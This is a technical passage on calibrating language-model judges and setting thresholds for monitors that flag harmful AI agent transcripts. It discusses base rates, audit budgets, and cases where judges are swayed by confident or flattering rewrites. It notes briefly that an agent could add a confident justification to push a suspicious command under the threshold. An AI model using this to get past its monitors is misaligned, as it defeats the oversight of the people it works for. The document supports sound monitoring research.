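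Here σ is the sigmoid, and a and b are the two numbers that make the observed labels most likely. Platt scaling is exactly right when the log odds of harm rise linearly with the score. This is true when harmful and benign scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, but not when their spreads differ. Because Platt scaling fits only two numbers, it is less likely to overfit.

Temperature scaling is simpler still. It divides the log odds by one number, the temperature, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme but can't move any of them across 0.5. This limit can leave a large calibration error. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested eleven models by asking how confident they were in their answers. On one benchmark, Gemma3-1B had a calibration error of 0.687, mostly because it was very confident and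 often wrong. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262, while Platt scaling, which can also shift the log odds, reduced it to 0.030.

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling had similar calibration errors in that study, but isotonic regression left fewer thresholds to choose from. The models used about 20 distinct confidence levels on average. Platt scaling kept them all, while isotonic regression merged them into about five, and in the worst cases into one. If the top group contains 5% of items, flagging only 0.1% requires using the original scores to break ties. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which calibrates the combined verdicts of several judges, also found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted there because the combined scores took few distinct values.

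### Wrong orders and context offsets

Platt scaling with a positive a is strictly increasing, so a benign item that scores higher than a harmful one still does after the mapping. AUROC stays the same, as do the pairs of detection and false-alarm rates that thresholds can achieve. Isotonic regression can turn some wrong orders into ties by merging scores. In the six-item example, this raises AUROC from 7/9 to 8/9 on the data used to fit it, but no threshold can separate the tied items afterwards.

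A mapping that also uses the context can do better. The judge described earlier scored a benign and a harmful item 2 and 3 in context A, and 6 and 7 in context B. Subtracting 2.5 from scores in A and 6.5 from scores in B, then applying the sigmoid, gives both benign items 0.38 and both harmful ones 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 now separates them, and pooled accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, even though the order within each context is unchanged.

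*MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) builds a mapping of this kind for online shops. A ranking model orders the products for each search by score, and a small network then turns each score into a probability that the customer will click. The network receives the score and the context, such as the search phrase and the customer's device, but nothing about the product. It can therefore learn that people click less on some devices, and a penalty in training makes it less likely to change the order of products within a search. On data from Allegro and AliExpress, calibration error within each device type or country was more than 10% lower than with other methods, including Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

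Context can also improve the pooled ranking itself. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) reports that, in job search, a calibration layer that used each item's position on the page raised AUROC for clicks from 0.6704 to 0.7095. People click more on items near the top, so part of this gain comes from predicting where they look rather than what suits them. A monitor could gain in the same way by learning which tasks attract attacks, but it could lose that gain when attackers move to other tasks.

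Shops have millions of clicks to learn from, whereas a company may have no confirmed harmful transcript for most of its agents' tasks. It may still be able to estimate each task's offset, because if harm is rare, nearly every transcript is benign and the average unlabelled score is close to the benign average. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the gap between languages by subtracting averages in a similar way. Subtraction also removes any real difference between tasks in how often harm occurs, and only labelled examples can restore it.

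### Correcting for prevalence

Researchers often build test sets in which half the items are harmful, because a realistic sample would contain hardly any. Probabilities that are calibrated on such a set are far too high for a real stream. The correction multiplies the odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

New odds = old odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] / [p_old / (1 − p_old)]

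A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If prevalence falls from one in two to one in 1,000, the new odds are 99 × 1/999, or about 0.099. The probability is therefore 0.099/1.099, or about 9%.

| Score calibrated on half-harmful data | Probability at one harmful item in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the items, so reviewers still see the same ones first. It matters to anyone who weighs the effort of a review against the harm of a miss, or who uses a fixed threshold such as 0.5. In Platt scaling, it lowers b by 6.9, the logarithm of 999. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it can't move probabilities across 0.5.

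The formula assumes that only prevalence differs between the test set and the stream, so harmful items must have the same distribution of scores in both, and so must benign items. This is doubtful for a set of matched pairs, in which each benign item comes from a context where someone thought to plant an attack. The benign items might mostly be database migrations and password changes, while the real stream is full of spelling fixes. If benign items in the stream reach a score of 0.99 ten times less often than those in the test set, the probability of harm at that score is about 50% rather than 9%, and if they reach it ten times more often, it is about 1%. Prevalence is also a guess in most deployments, and a guess ten times too high makes the odds ten times too high.

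### How many labels recent studies needed

Recent work on judges suggests that a few dozen to a few hundred labels can be enough to fit a simple mapping, provided that both outcomes are common. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled examples already reduced calibration error substantially for models answering mathematics questions, although two of the data sets needed more for stable gains. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared methods on Laya, an open model that returns a decision with a confidence score. It reports how many labels each method needed, for each group of similar questions, to bring average calibration error below 65% of its original level:

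| Method | Labels per group |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 20 |
| Histogram (average outcome in each score range) | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 |

Temperature scaling was the quickest method but ended with a higher error than Platt scaling (0.078 versus 0.046 with 320 labels per group).

Calibrating a judge with too few labels can make it less accurate. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) calibrated a judge that rates critiques of artworks. Its average error was 0.454 before calibration. With 50 labels, the error rose to 0.457 with a sigmoid and 0.461 with isotonic regression. With all 295 labels, it fell to 0.446 and 0.449, both less than 2% below the original error.

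*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) reports the most direct test of how many labels a threshold needs. JEV is a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and a probability. The system accepts JEV's verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to GPT-6, which costs far more. The aim was to accept as many of JEV's verdicts as possible while staying within two percentage points of GPT-6's accuracy.

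They compared two rules for choosing the threshold. For each labelled case, let d be 1 if the combined system is right and GPT-6 is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The point rule accepts a threshold if the average of d is at least −0.02. The lower-bound rule allows for chance, using the standard deviation s of d over n labels:

average d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

If the system loses two cases in 100 and gains none, the average is exactly −0.02 and the point rule accepts the threshold. The lower bound is about −0.043, so the lower-bound rule rejects it. Li and colleagues drew random sets of labels from 1,850 response pairs, chose a threshold from each, and tested it on the remaining pairs. The table shows how often the chosen threshold lost more than two points.

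| Rule | 96 labels | 192 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Point rule | 40–50% | 40–50% |
| Lower-bound rule | About 5% | About 5% |
| Lower-bound rule, separate thresholds for the two benchmarks | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Doubling the number of labels helped much less than changing the rule or setting a threshold for each benchmark. A shared threshold failed because most of the labels came from RewardBench, where JEV was reliable, so a lenient threshold looked safe even though JEV was much weaker on the other benchmark, JudgeBench. Li and colleagues then used the lower-bound rule with 100 labels on each of two new sets of pairs. The rule gave strict thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, and the system matched GPT-6's accuracy on both sets while sending 74% of the cases to GPT-6.

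These numbers don't apply when harm is rare. JEV was wrong on about 7% of the RewardBench pairs and 21% of the JudgeBench pairs, so 96 labels included plenty of its mistakes. But if one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 192 contains no harmful transcript about 83% of the time. A developer would have to add harmful examples from tests or past incidents and then correct for prevalence, which requires more assumptions. Certifying a low false-alarm rate also takes a minimum number of benign cases, no matter how simple the mapping is.

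Mappings also transfer poorly between tasks. The best temperature for JEV was 0.65 on RewardBench, which made its probabilities more extreme, and 4.45 on HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy, which made them much less extreme. On new cases from the same benchmark, temperatures fitted to a small sample improved JEV's probabilities on HaluEval but made them worse on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

Published label counts can leave out some of the labels a method needs. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) combined up to seven judges, using between 20 and 800 labels to fit the combination. It also needed separate labels to rank the judges and to choose among the fitted combinations. On the smallest benchmark, these added 200 labels, so a result reported for 20 labels used 220, not counting the test set.

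Simple combinations of verdicts, such as a calibrated average, had lower squared error than a table with a separate estimate for every pattern of verdicts in 16 of 20 comparisons. In 11 of these, the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. The table did better in an artificial task where the right answer depended on the exact pattern of six verdicts, once it had enough labels to cover the patterns.

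### Training for order and scale together

Instead of fitting a mapping afterwards, developers can train the model on both goals. Sculley proposed this in 2010 under the name combined regression and ranking. The method minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

Loss = α × ranking loss + (1 − α) × regression loss

The ranking loss depends on differences between scores, and the regression loss compares each score with that item's own label. According to Menon and colleagues, Sculley found that a model trained on both losses generally ranked as well as one trained for ranking alone, and that combining them sometimes improved the regression.

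Menon and colleagues tested it against their own method, which trains for ranking first and then applies isotonic regression. The three tasks were predicting errors in following up hospital laboratory results, choosing whom to ask for a charitable donation when each letter costs money, and GCAT, a classification task in which only some of the positive examples had labels.

| Method | Hospital: squared error | Donations: AUROC | Donations: profit | GCAT: squared error |
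|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0458 | 0.6160 | $13,338 | 0.0579 |
| Logistic regression, then isotonic | 0.0461 | 0.6160 | $12,862 | 0.0423 |
| Combined regression and ranking | 0.0461 | 0.6162 | $13,250 | 0.0557 |
| Ranking loss, then isotonic | 0.0460 | 0.6162 | $13,671 | 0.0419 |

Training a model to rank and then calibrating its scores earned the most on the donation data and had the lowest error on GCAT. But adding isotonic regression to plain logistic regression works nearly as well on GCAT, so isotonic regression accounts for almost all of the gain there. No method improved on plain logistic regression in the hospital data. The donation results come from a single test set, so the differences in profit may be partly luck, but profits differ by up to $809 between methods with practically the same AUROC.

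Advertising drove much of the later work, because advertisers pay according to the predicted chance of a click. *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback* (2024) traces combined losses in click prediction back to a 2015 system for Twitter's timeline. Purchases are rarer than clicks, and usually fewer than one in 10,000 displayed adverts leads to a purchase. *Ranking and Calibrating Click Attributed Purchases in Performance Display Advertising* predicts purchases with a ranking model, then calibrates its scores in a separate step.

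*Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to fix the scale during training. With a pure ranking loss, the average score is unconstrained and can drift towards infinity during training. This drift causes numerical failures that calibrating afterwards doesn't prevent. The paper tests three remedies: a weighted sum like Sculley's, a network with separate outputs for ranking and regression, and a loss that adds an imaginary item to every list.

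The imaginary item always has a score of 0 and a label y₀, which the developer chooses once for all lists. Adding a constant to the real scores now changes their distance from the imaginary item, so it changes the loss. For a version based on the softmax function, the loss is lowest when each real item has

Score = log(expected label / y₀)

If y₀ is 0.1, a result that 20% of people click should score log 2, or 0.69, for any search. The imaginary item serves the same purpose for search results as the option of rejecting every response serves for a reward model. Yan and colleagues report nearly optimal ranking and calibration on public data and Google's advertising data, and Google deployed the methods in an advertising system.

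A weighted sum can force a compromise, because the scores that minimise the ranking loss may not minimise the regression loss. Later methods try to reduce this conflict. *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (Sheng, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives each item one score for "click" and another for "no click". The difference between the two determines the click probability, while the ranking loss compares each score across items with different labels. Both ranking and calibration improved in offline tests and in a live trial at Alibaba. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) lists several other methods. One of them, RCR, changes the ranking loss to make it compatible with regression. Another, from *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024), compares new scores with stored scores from the model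 already in use.

Training on both goals has not removed the need for later calibration. In a comparison by Bajger and colleagues that included RCR, their separate mapping still had the lowest calibration error within devices and countries. Hallman (2026) describes an eBay system that also adds a final step, a logistic regression that combines the outputs of a model that scores products individually and a model that compares them in pairs.

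All of these methods need a label for each item, which a shop gets by recording whether a customer clicks. Preference data for reward models contain no such labels, so the regression loss has nothing to fit. To train a monitor this way, developers would need people to label individual transcripts as harmful or benign, with enough harmful examples for the monitor to learn from.

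## Do language-model judges do better when comparing or when scoring alone?

Strong judges usually order two responses more accurately when they see both at once, mainly because they give many different responses the same standalone score. But confident wording sways some judges more when they compare, and small models often do better scoring alone. A monitor can't use most of the advantage of comparison because it has nothing to compare a transcript with. It can still get finer scores by using the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible answers.

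### How a judge produces each answer

A prompted judge is an ordinary language model with instructions. For a standalone score, the prompt contains the task, one response and a scale, such as 1 to 10. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually takes the most likely number as the score. For a comparison, the prompt contains two responses, and the model chooses A, B or sometimes a tie. Many judges favour the response in one position, so careful researchers run the comparison twice with the order swapped and combine the answers.

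A standalone prompt rarely defines the difference between a 6 and a 7, and models tend to use only a few numbers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 15 Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps and gave every one either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the detail was lost only when it had to give a number. Other judges give mostly high scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the responses that GPT-4 had preferred often scored above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. When judges rated the same response ten times, at least a fifth of the ratings differed from that response's most frequent rating, which is enough to reverse many such small gaps.

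In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. Compared with a 0-to-5 scale, the other scales moved 14.2% of individual scores by more than 10 points. They also tested ranges of equal width in different places. On a range of 6.0 to 7.0, 16% of scores moved by more than 10 points, but on a range of 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did. Scores tend to gather at familiar values, which would explain the difference. If the judge gives an excellent answer a 7, that score converts to 100 on the first range but 80 on the second.

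### The same pairs in both formats

Landesberg tested both formats on the same 7,000 pairs of responses. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, then compared the two in each pair directly, with ties allowed.

| Measure | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy when the judge did not tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
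| Share of possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Apart from rounding, each figure in the last row is twice the accuracy in the row above, minus one, so the tripling of the gain and the 20-point rise in accuracy are the same result on two scales.

Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, one response had a higher reference score, but GPT-5 gave both the same score when it scored them separately. When it compared the two responses directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its choices were right. GPT-5 could therefore tell most of these responses apart, even though it had scored them equally.

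The sample included 500 easy control pairs, in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, and these inflate both columns. If both formats got all 500 right, removing them would lower accuracy to about 57% for standalone scoring and 79% for comparison, and the share of possible gain to about 15% and 58%. Comparison's advantage would then be slightly larger.

The advantage was less reliable when the judge had to pick the best of four responses. On 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons achieved 51.3% of the possible gain, against 20.7% for separate scores, although hardly any prompts had all six comparisons. In a smaller test with every comparison, separate scoring did better:

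- With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, separate scores achieved 26.2% of the possible gain and comparisons 12.3%.
- With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%.

Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are too small to establish that comparison is worse, but they show that the large gain on pairs may not carry over to larger sets.

Repeated scoring also breaks ties. At least two responses tied for GPT-5's top score on 99% of 500 prompts. Averaging five scores for each response cut this to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the ties were probably broken by noise.

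*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that ranking creative writing by standalone scores was 4.5 times noisier than comparing it directly. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave 42% of its ratings the middle score of 3 out of 5. The estimate divides by the slope relating the judge's scores to those of human experts. That slope was 0.028, barely distinguishable from zero, so a slightly different sample could have produced a ratio several times larger or smaller. Direct comparison was also poor, with 55% accuracy on pairs one point apart and 56% on the few pairs four points apart.

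### When comparison makes a judge easier to sway

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that judges were less swayed by style when they scored responses alone. They recorded which of two chatbot responses a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. Across four open Llama and Qwen models, the judge switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each response from 1 to 7.

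Coarse scores may account for part of the difference. In a separate set of prompts, both responses followed all the formatting instructions, the only thing the judges were supposed to assess. Standalone scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while comparisons tied on 2% to 7%. A tie was the right answer, so standalone scoring did better. But a judge that gives nearly everything the same score will also have few flips, because a rewrite can influence the judge without being enough to change its score.

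Another experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers paired a response that followed all three instructions with one that broke some of them, then made the worse response more assertive. When it broke one or two instructions, accuracy fell sharply in direct comparisons but stayed about the same with standalone scores. A judge that couldn't detect differences would have done badly with both methods.

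The judges in these tests are old models, and the study left out GPT models, partly because of their strong position bias. Landesberg cites *The Comparative Trap* (2025), in which comparison also amplified judges' biases. *The Comparative Trap* did not rerun the flip test, though, and no one appears to have done so with current models.

The 9% is only mildly reassuring for monitoring. A flip requires the rewritten response to beat a specific other response. But an agent that adds a confident justification to a suspicious command only has to move the command's score across the threshold, which may take a much smaller change.

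### Reading the whole distribution

A judge's most likely score leaves out what it considered nearly as likely. Suppose a monitor rates two transcripts for suspicion from 1 to 10, with these probabilities:

- The first transcript has a 90% chance of a 2 and a 10% chance of a 1.
- The second has a 70% chance of a 2 and a 30% chance of a 9.

The most likely score is 2 for both, but the expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, is 1.9 for the first and 4.1 for the second. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that taking the most likely score maps different distributions to the same number, while the expected score can distinguish them.

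Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods across four judges, two benchmarks and several prompt formats. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. For standalone scoring on RewardBench, without written reasoning, the results were:

| Judge | Ties with most likely score | Accuracy with most likely score | Accuracy with expected score |
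|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the gain. The expected score was right on 72% of the pairs that GPT-4o had tied. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so accuracy on those pairs rose by 22 points. They make up 17% of all pairs, so breaking ties added 3.7 of the 4 points gained overall. By the same calculation, it added 6.7 of the 7.1 points for Llama.

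When the researchers replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs. This fits with Landesberg's results, where GPT-5 used only roughly 20 different scores on a 0-to-100 scale.

Expected scores also cut GPT-4o's disadvantage in standalone scoring from 6.5 points to 2.5, measured against the 90.5% it reached when it compared responses directly. The smaller models did better when scoring each response alone. Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% with standalone scores but at most 74.2% when it had to name the better response. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a more capable judge can make good use of seeing both responses at once.

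The method helps less when a model explains its answer before scoring, because the model then usually puts most of its probability on one number. GPT-4o's scores had an average standard deviation of about 10% of the scale without an explanation and 4% with one. This limits the method's use in current monitors, since the strongest models normally reason before answering. Many commercial services also don't reveal the token probabilities it needs. Averaging the scores from several runs is a rough substitute, but it takes several times as much compute.

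It is less clear whether expected scores improve a monitor's threshold, because these experiments tested the order of matched pairs. Expected scores allow more thresholds, including stricter ones when many benign transcripts share the top score, but they help only if harmful transcripts tend to get higher expected scores than benign ones.

Expected scores also don't remove context offsets. If a judge scores every password task two points too high, its expected scores will be about two points too high. The researchers reported that the squared error of the predicted preference fell for both judges, but this measures calibration on preferences, not on single responses. Someone who wants to use expected scores in a monitor should compare detection rates with and without them at the same low false-alarm rate.

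### One scale, different judges

Two judges can agree on the order of responses and still disagree about how many are acceptable. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without edits. Every configuration ordered responses to the same task better than chance, and 25 were right on at least 60% of pairs. But the share of responses scored 7 or higher ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across configurations, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

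Matching the workers' average score wouldn't have fixed this. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average, yet its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points too high because its scores bunched near the threshold. The best judge was also only slightly better at ordering responses than a simple model that only counted words and was trained on the workers' ratings. The judge ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for the simple model. Each response was rated by only one worker, so some of the measured disagreement between judges and workers comes from differences among the workers.

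The same study shows the risk of choosing a format by how well it orders responses. When a fine-tuned judge scored about five responses together, with examples of past ratings, it ordered them better than when it scored each alone, but its averages for tasks and occupations agreed less well with the workers' averages. Lyu and Thompson found the same pattern on separate tasks and workers, using criteria they had fixed in advance. They changed the examples and the questions along with the format, so the experiment doesn't show that viewing responses together caused the weaker agreement.

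*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a working monitor. At a large US retailer, a judge scores from 1 to 10 how well a recommended product suits the item a shopper is viewing, and low scores raise an alert. For example, it gave a 1 to nappies recommended alongside flavoured beer. The researchers tested three judges on 421 human-labelled pairs and found that the judges used the scale differently. They then gave all three a prompt tuned for o3, the deployed judge.

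| Judge | Best threshold, original prompt | AUROC, original prompt | AUROC, prompt tuned for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 | 0.871 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.836 | 0.528 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.856 | 0.668 |

The new prompt must have lowered AUROC to 0.528 by changing the order of GPT-5's scores or merging many of them into ties, because stretching or shifting the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. A company that replaces the model behind its monitor therefore has to retest the prompt as well as the threshold. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), however, two GPT-OSS judges' scores stayed in nearly the same order under three prompts, with rank correlations above 0.9, although the prompts changed the score scales. Those scores were averages over 64 runs, which would have removed much of the noise.

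The retailer kept the tuned prompt even though it lowered o3's AUROC. The prompt produced fewer alerts and output that software could read more reliably. For recommendations of related items, the most common type, it cut false alarms from 16.3% to 9.8% and raised precision from 67% to 76%. But for substitute products, the detection rate fell from 63% to 32%.

The retailer's threshold of 3, chosen on recommendations, did almost as well on search results as the best threshold for search. Even with the original prompt, however, o3 had a false-alarm rate of 6.5% for substitutes and 33% for product bundles at that threshold. These rates were tolerable because between 18% and 40% of the test pairs were bad, but they would not be if harm were rare.

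### A guarantee for accepted comparisons

An unsure judge could decline to answer. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) introduced a three-step method that accepts only the more certain comparisons and limits the share of accepted comparisons that are wrong.

1. The judge compares the two responses in both orders, and the method averages the probability it gives to the first response. If that probability is 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the average is 0.7.
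2. The method turns the average into an uncertainty score, the entropy, which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1. A judge that changes its mind when the order changes therefore counts as uncertain.
3. Labelled pairs determine how much uncertainty to accept. For a target error rate α, the method picks the most lenient cut-off at which

Errors among accepted pairs ≤ α × (number of accepted pairs) − 1

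With a target of 10%, a cut-off that accepts 200 labelled pairs may include at most 19 errors. The limit is 19 rather than 20 to allow for the next, unlabelled pair being wrong. If no cut-off qualifies, the method accepts nothing.

With this target, the average error rate among accepted comparisons was between 9.7% and 9.9% for four judges on three benchmarks. Meeting the target meant leaving some comparisons undecided. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the smallest judge decided only 25% of pairs and the largest 54%. On RewardBench, the range was 59% to 98%.

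The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled pairs, and only if new pairs come from the same mix as the labelled ones. It also assumes that one response in each pair is better, since the researchers removed ties. The transcripts a monitor sees don't reliably meet either condition, because tasks change, attackers adapt, and most transcripts have no better or worse counterpart.

Applying the same rule to single transcripts would not be enough. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that calls everything benign catches no harm but is wrong only 0.1% of the time, far below a 10% limit. Applying the rule only to flagged transcripts would limit false flags to at most 10% of all flags, but the formula would then require at least ten correct flags among the labelled transcripts, even if no flags were false. With one harmful transcript in 1,000, a perfect monitor would need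 about 10,000 labelled transcripts to produce ten correct flags. The rule would still not limit how much harm an imperfect monitor missed. Badshah and colleagues leave standalone evaluation to future work.

### Which format for which decision

Comparison suits decisions that are themselves comparisons, most clearly ranking AI systems over many questions. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, points out that a single judge may score particular systems too high or too low, and that adding questions doesn't average this out. In tests of six current judges giving standalone scores, these errors limited a single judge's reliability to between 0.80 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the benchmark. In a test of 11 systems, comparison raised the limit to 0.99. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so judges have to see each pair in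 both orders.

A strong judge should also compare when choosing between two responses to one prompt, provided that irrelevant changes of style don't sway it in tests. With a small judge, or with four or more responses, expected or averaged standalone scores are worth trying first, since they take less compute than comparisons and sometimes do better.

Flagging requires a standalone score. If a monitor instead compared each new transcript with a known safe run of the same task and flagged the new one when it looked worse, most new transcripts would be just as safe as the old one. The judge would have to call a tie almost every time to avoid false alarms. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested called only 2% to 7% of equally good pairs a tie. If such a judge picked a side at random in the rest, the monitor would flag nearly half of all safe transcripts. Newer judges may be more willing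 to call a tie.

Comparison could still help after flagging, when reviewers need to choose what to read. Comparing every pair among 100,000 flagged transcripts would take about five billion comparisons, but a shortlist of the 200 highest-scoring ones has only 19,900 pairs, or 39,800 comparisons in both orders. Comparing the shortlisted transcripts might separate those that share a top score. But the judge would have to decide whether a suspicious database migration is worse than a suspicious test repair, whereas the experiments on pairs described here compared responses to the same prompt.

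## How is a threshold set when reviewers can read only a few cases?

When the transcripts have already been collected, reviewers can sort them by score and read from the top until their time runs out, so they don't need a threshold. A monitor that acts while an agent is still working needs one, and developers usually set it by scoring benign transcripts and choosing a level that few of them reach. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1% takes at least 299 independent benign transcripts. Even at a 1% rate, about 99% of flags will be false if one transcript in 10,000 is harmful.

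### Two kinds of audit budget

An audit budget can cap the share of all items that reviewers read, or it can cap the false-alarm rate, which counts only benign items. With prevalence p, detection rate D and false-alarm rate F, the two are related by

Share of all items flagged = pD + (1 − p)F

When harm is rare, a cap on the share of all items flagged is nearly the same as a cap on the false-alarm rate, because harmful items add almost nothing to the total flagged. The two caps differ greatly in a test set where half the items are harmful. There, a 2% cap on all items would limit even a perfect monitor to catching 4% of the harm, while a 2% cap on false alarms would let it catch everything. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports that researchers judge trusted monitoring, in which a trusted model scores another model's work, under budgets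 of this kind, and that an influential early study used 2%. The paper itself caps the false-alarm rate, because developers can set that cap from benign transcripts alone, however common misuse is.

### When order is enough

Suppose reviewers can read 1% of a day's 100,000 transcripts. They sort them by score and read the top 1,000. Stretching or shifting all the scores would not change which transcripts they read, so calibration doesn't matter. The scores must still rank transcripts from different tasks correctly against each other, because a password rotation and a spelling fix are ranked in the same list.

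OpenAI describes a live monitor that pauses a long-running agent and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A live monitor can't wait for the rest of the batch, so its threshold has to come from past scores. This means the scores' values matter as well as their order. If a new agent's transcripts score slightly higher, reviewers of a finished batch still read the top 1,000, but a threshold set last month might flag 5,000.

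Anyone who wants to justify the size of the review budget needs probabilities too. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example in which a monitor sends suspicious drafts of customer messages to a senior member of staff. A missed error costs $50, a review of a correct draft costs $0.42, and 2% of drafts contain errors. Reviewing a draft is worthwhile if its chance of containing an error is above 0.42/50.42, or about 0.8%. The average draft is above that, so reviewing every draft would cost less than reviewing none ($0.41 per draft against $1.00), if reviewers catch every error. If only one draft in 10,000 contained an error, reviewers should read only those with more than 80 times the average risk, which an ordering alone can't identify.

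Combining monitors also requires calibrated scores. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, and two calibrated monitors each give a particular transcript a 1% chance of being harmful. Each has multiplied the odds by about 100. If their errors are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 10,000, which raises the chance of harm to about 50%. Monitors built on the same language model probably share many errors, so the combined chance would be lower. If the scores were uncalibrated and an operator used the higher of the two, most flags would come from whichever monitor tends to give higher scores.

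### A hundred harmful transcripts in a million

In the same symbols,

Precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

If 100 of a million transcripts are harmful, a monitor that catches 75% of them and falsely flags 1% of the rest produces 75 true flags and 9,999 false ones, a precision of 0.7%. Reviewers who picked 50 of these flags at random would have about a 31% chance of seeing at least one harmful transcript.

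A stricter threshold helps, but it detects fewer harmful cases. The table uses the earlier normal model, with the monitor whose harmful scores had twice the spread of its benign scores.

| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 62 | 1,000 | 5.8% |
| 0.01% | 49 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 38 | 10 | 79% |

Reviewers who read this monitor's 50 highest-scoring transcripts would find about 39 harmful ones. They would find five or six using the monitor with equal spreads, and almost certainly none using the one with tightly bunched harmful scores, although all three monitors have an AUROC of 0.95. Under the normal model, at least, the number of harmful transcripts that reviewers with little time find depends heavily on how the monitor orders its highest-scoring transcripts.

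*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through this arithmetic for a hypothetical small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. If the detector caught every intrusion record and raised one false alarm per 100,000 benign records, two-thirds of alarms would be real. Cutting detection to 70% would only lower that share to 58%, so false alarms limit precision far more than misses do.

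Axelsson also worried about how false alarms affect the people who answer them. There were no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. A burglar can exploit this by testing an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. A second model that filters the flags, like Anthropic's, reduces this problem but may also discard some true flags.

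The fallacy can also make the unflagged transcripts seem more reassuring than they should. The monitor leaves 989,926 of the million transcripts unflagged, and 99.997% of those are benign, compared with 99.99% of the full million.

Another response is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal. In the example with 75% detection and 1% false alarms, an agent flagged once has a 0.7% chance of being harmful, and a second independent flag would raise that to 36%. But false alarms often share a cause, so the second flag may not be independent. For example, an agent that rotates passwords all day may trigger the monitor every time. Waiting also means a harmful agent can do more damage before the operator acts.

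Very low flag rates are possible in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts across tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and that many came from deliberate tests. The monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported, but the amount of harm that both missed is unknown.

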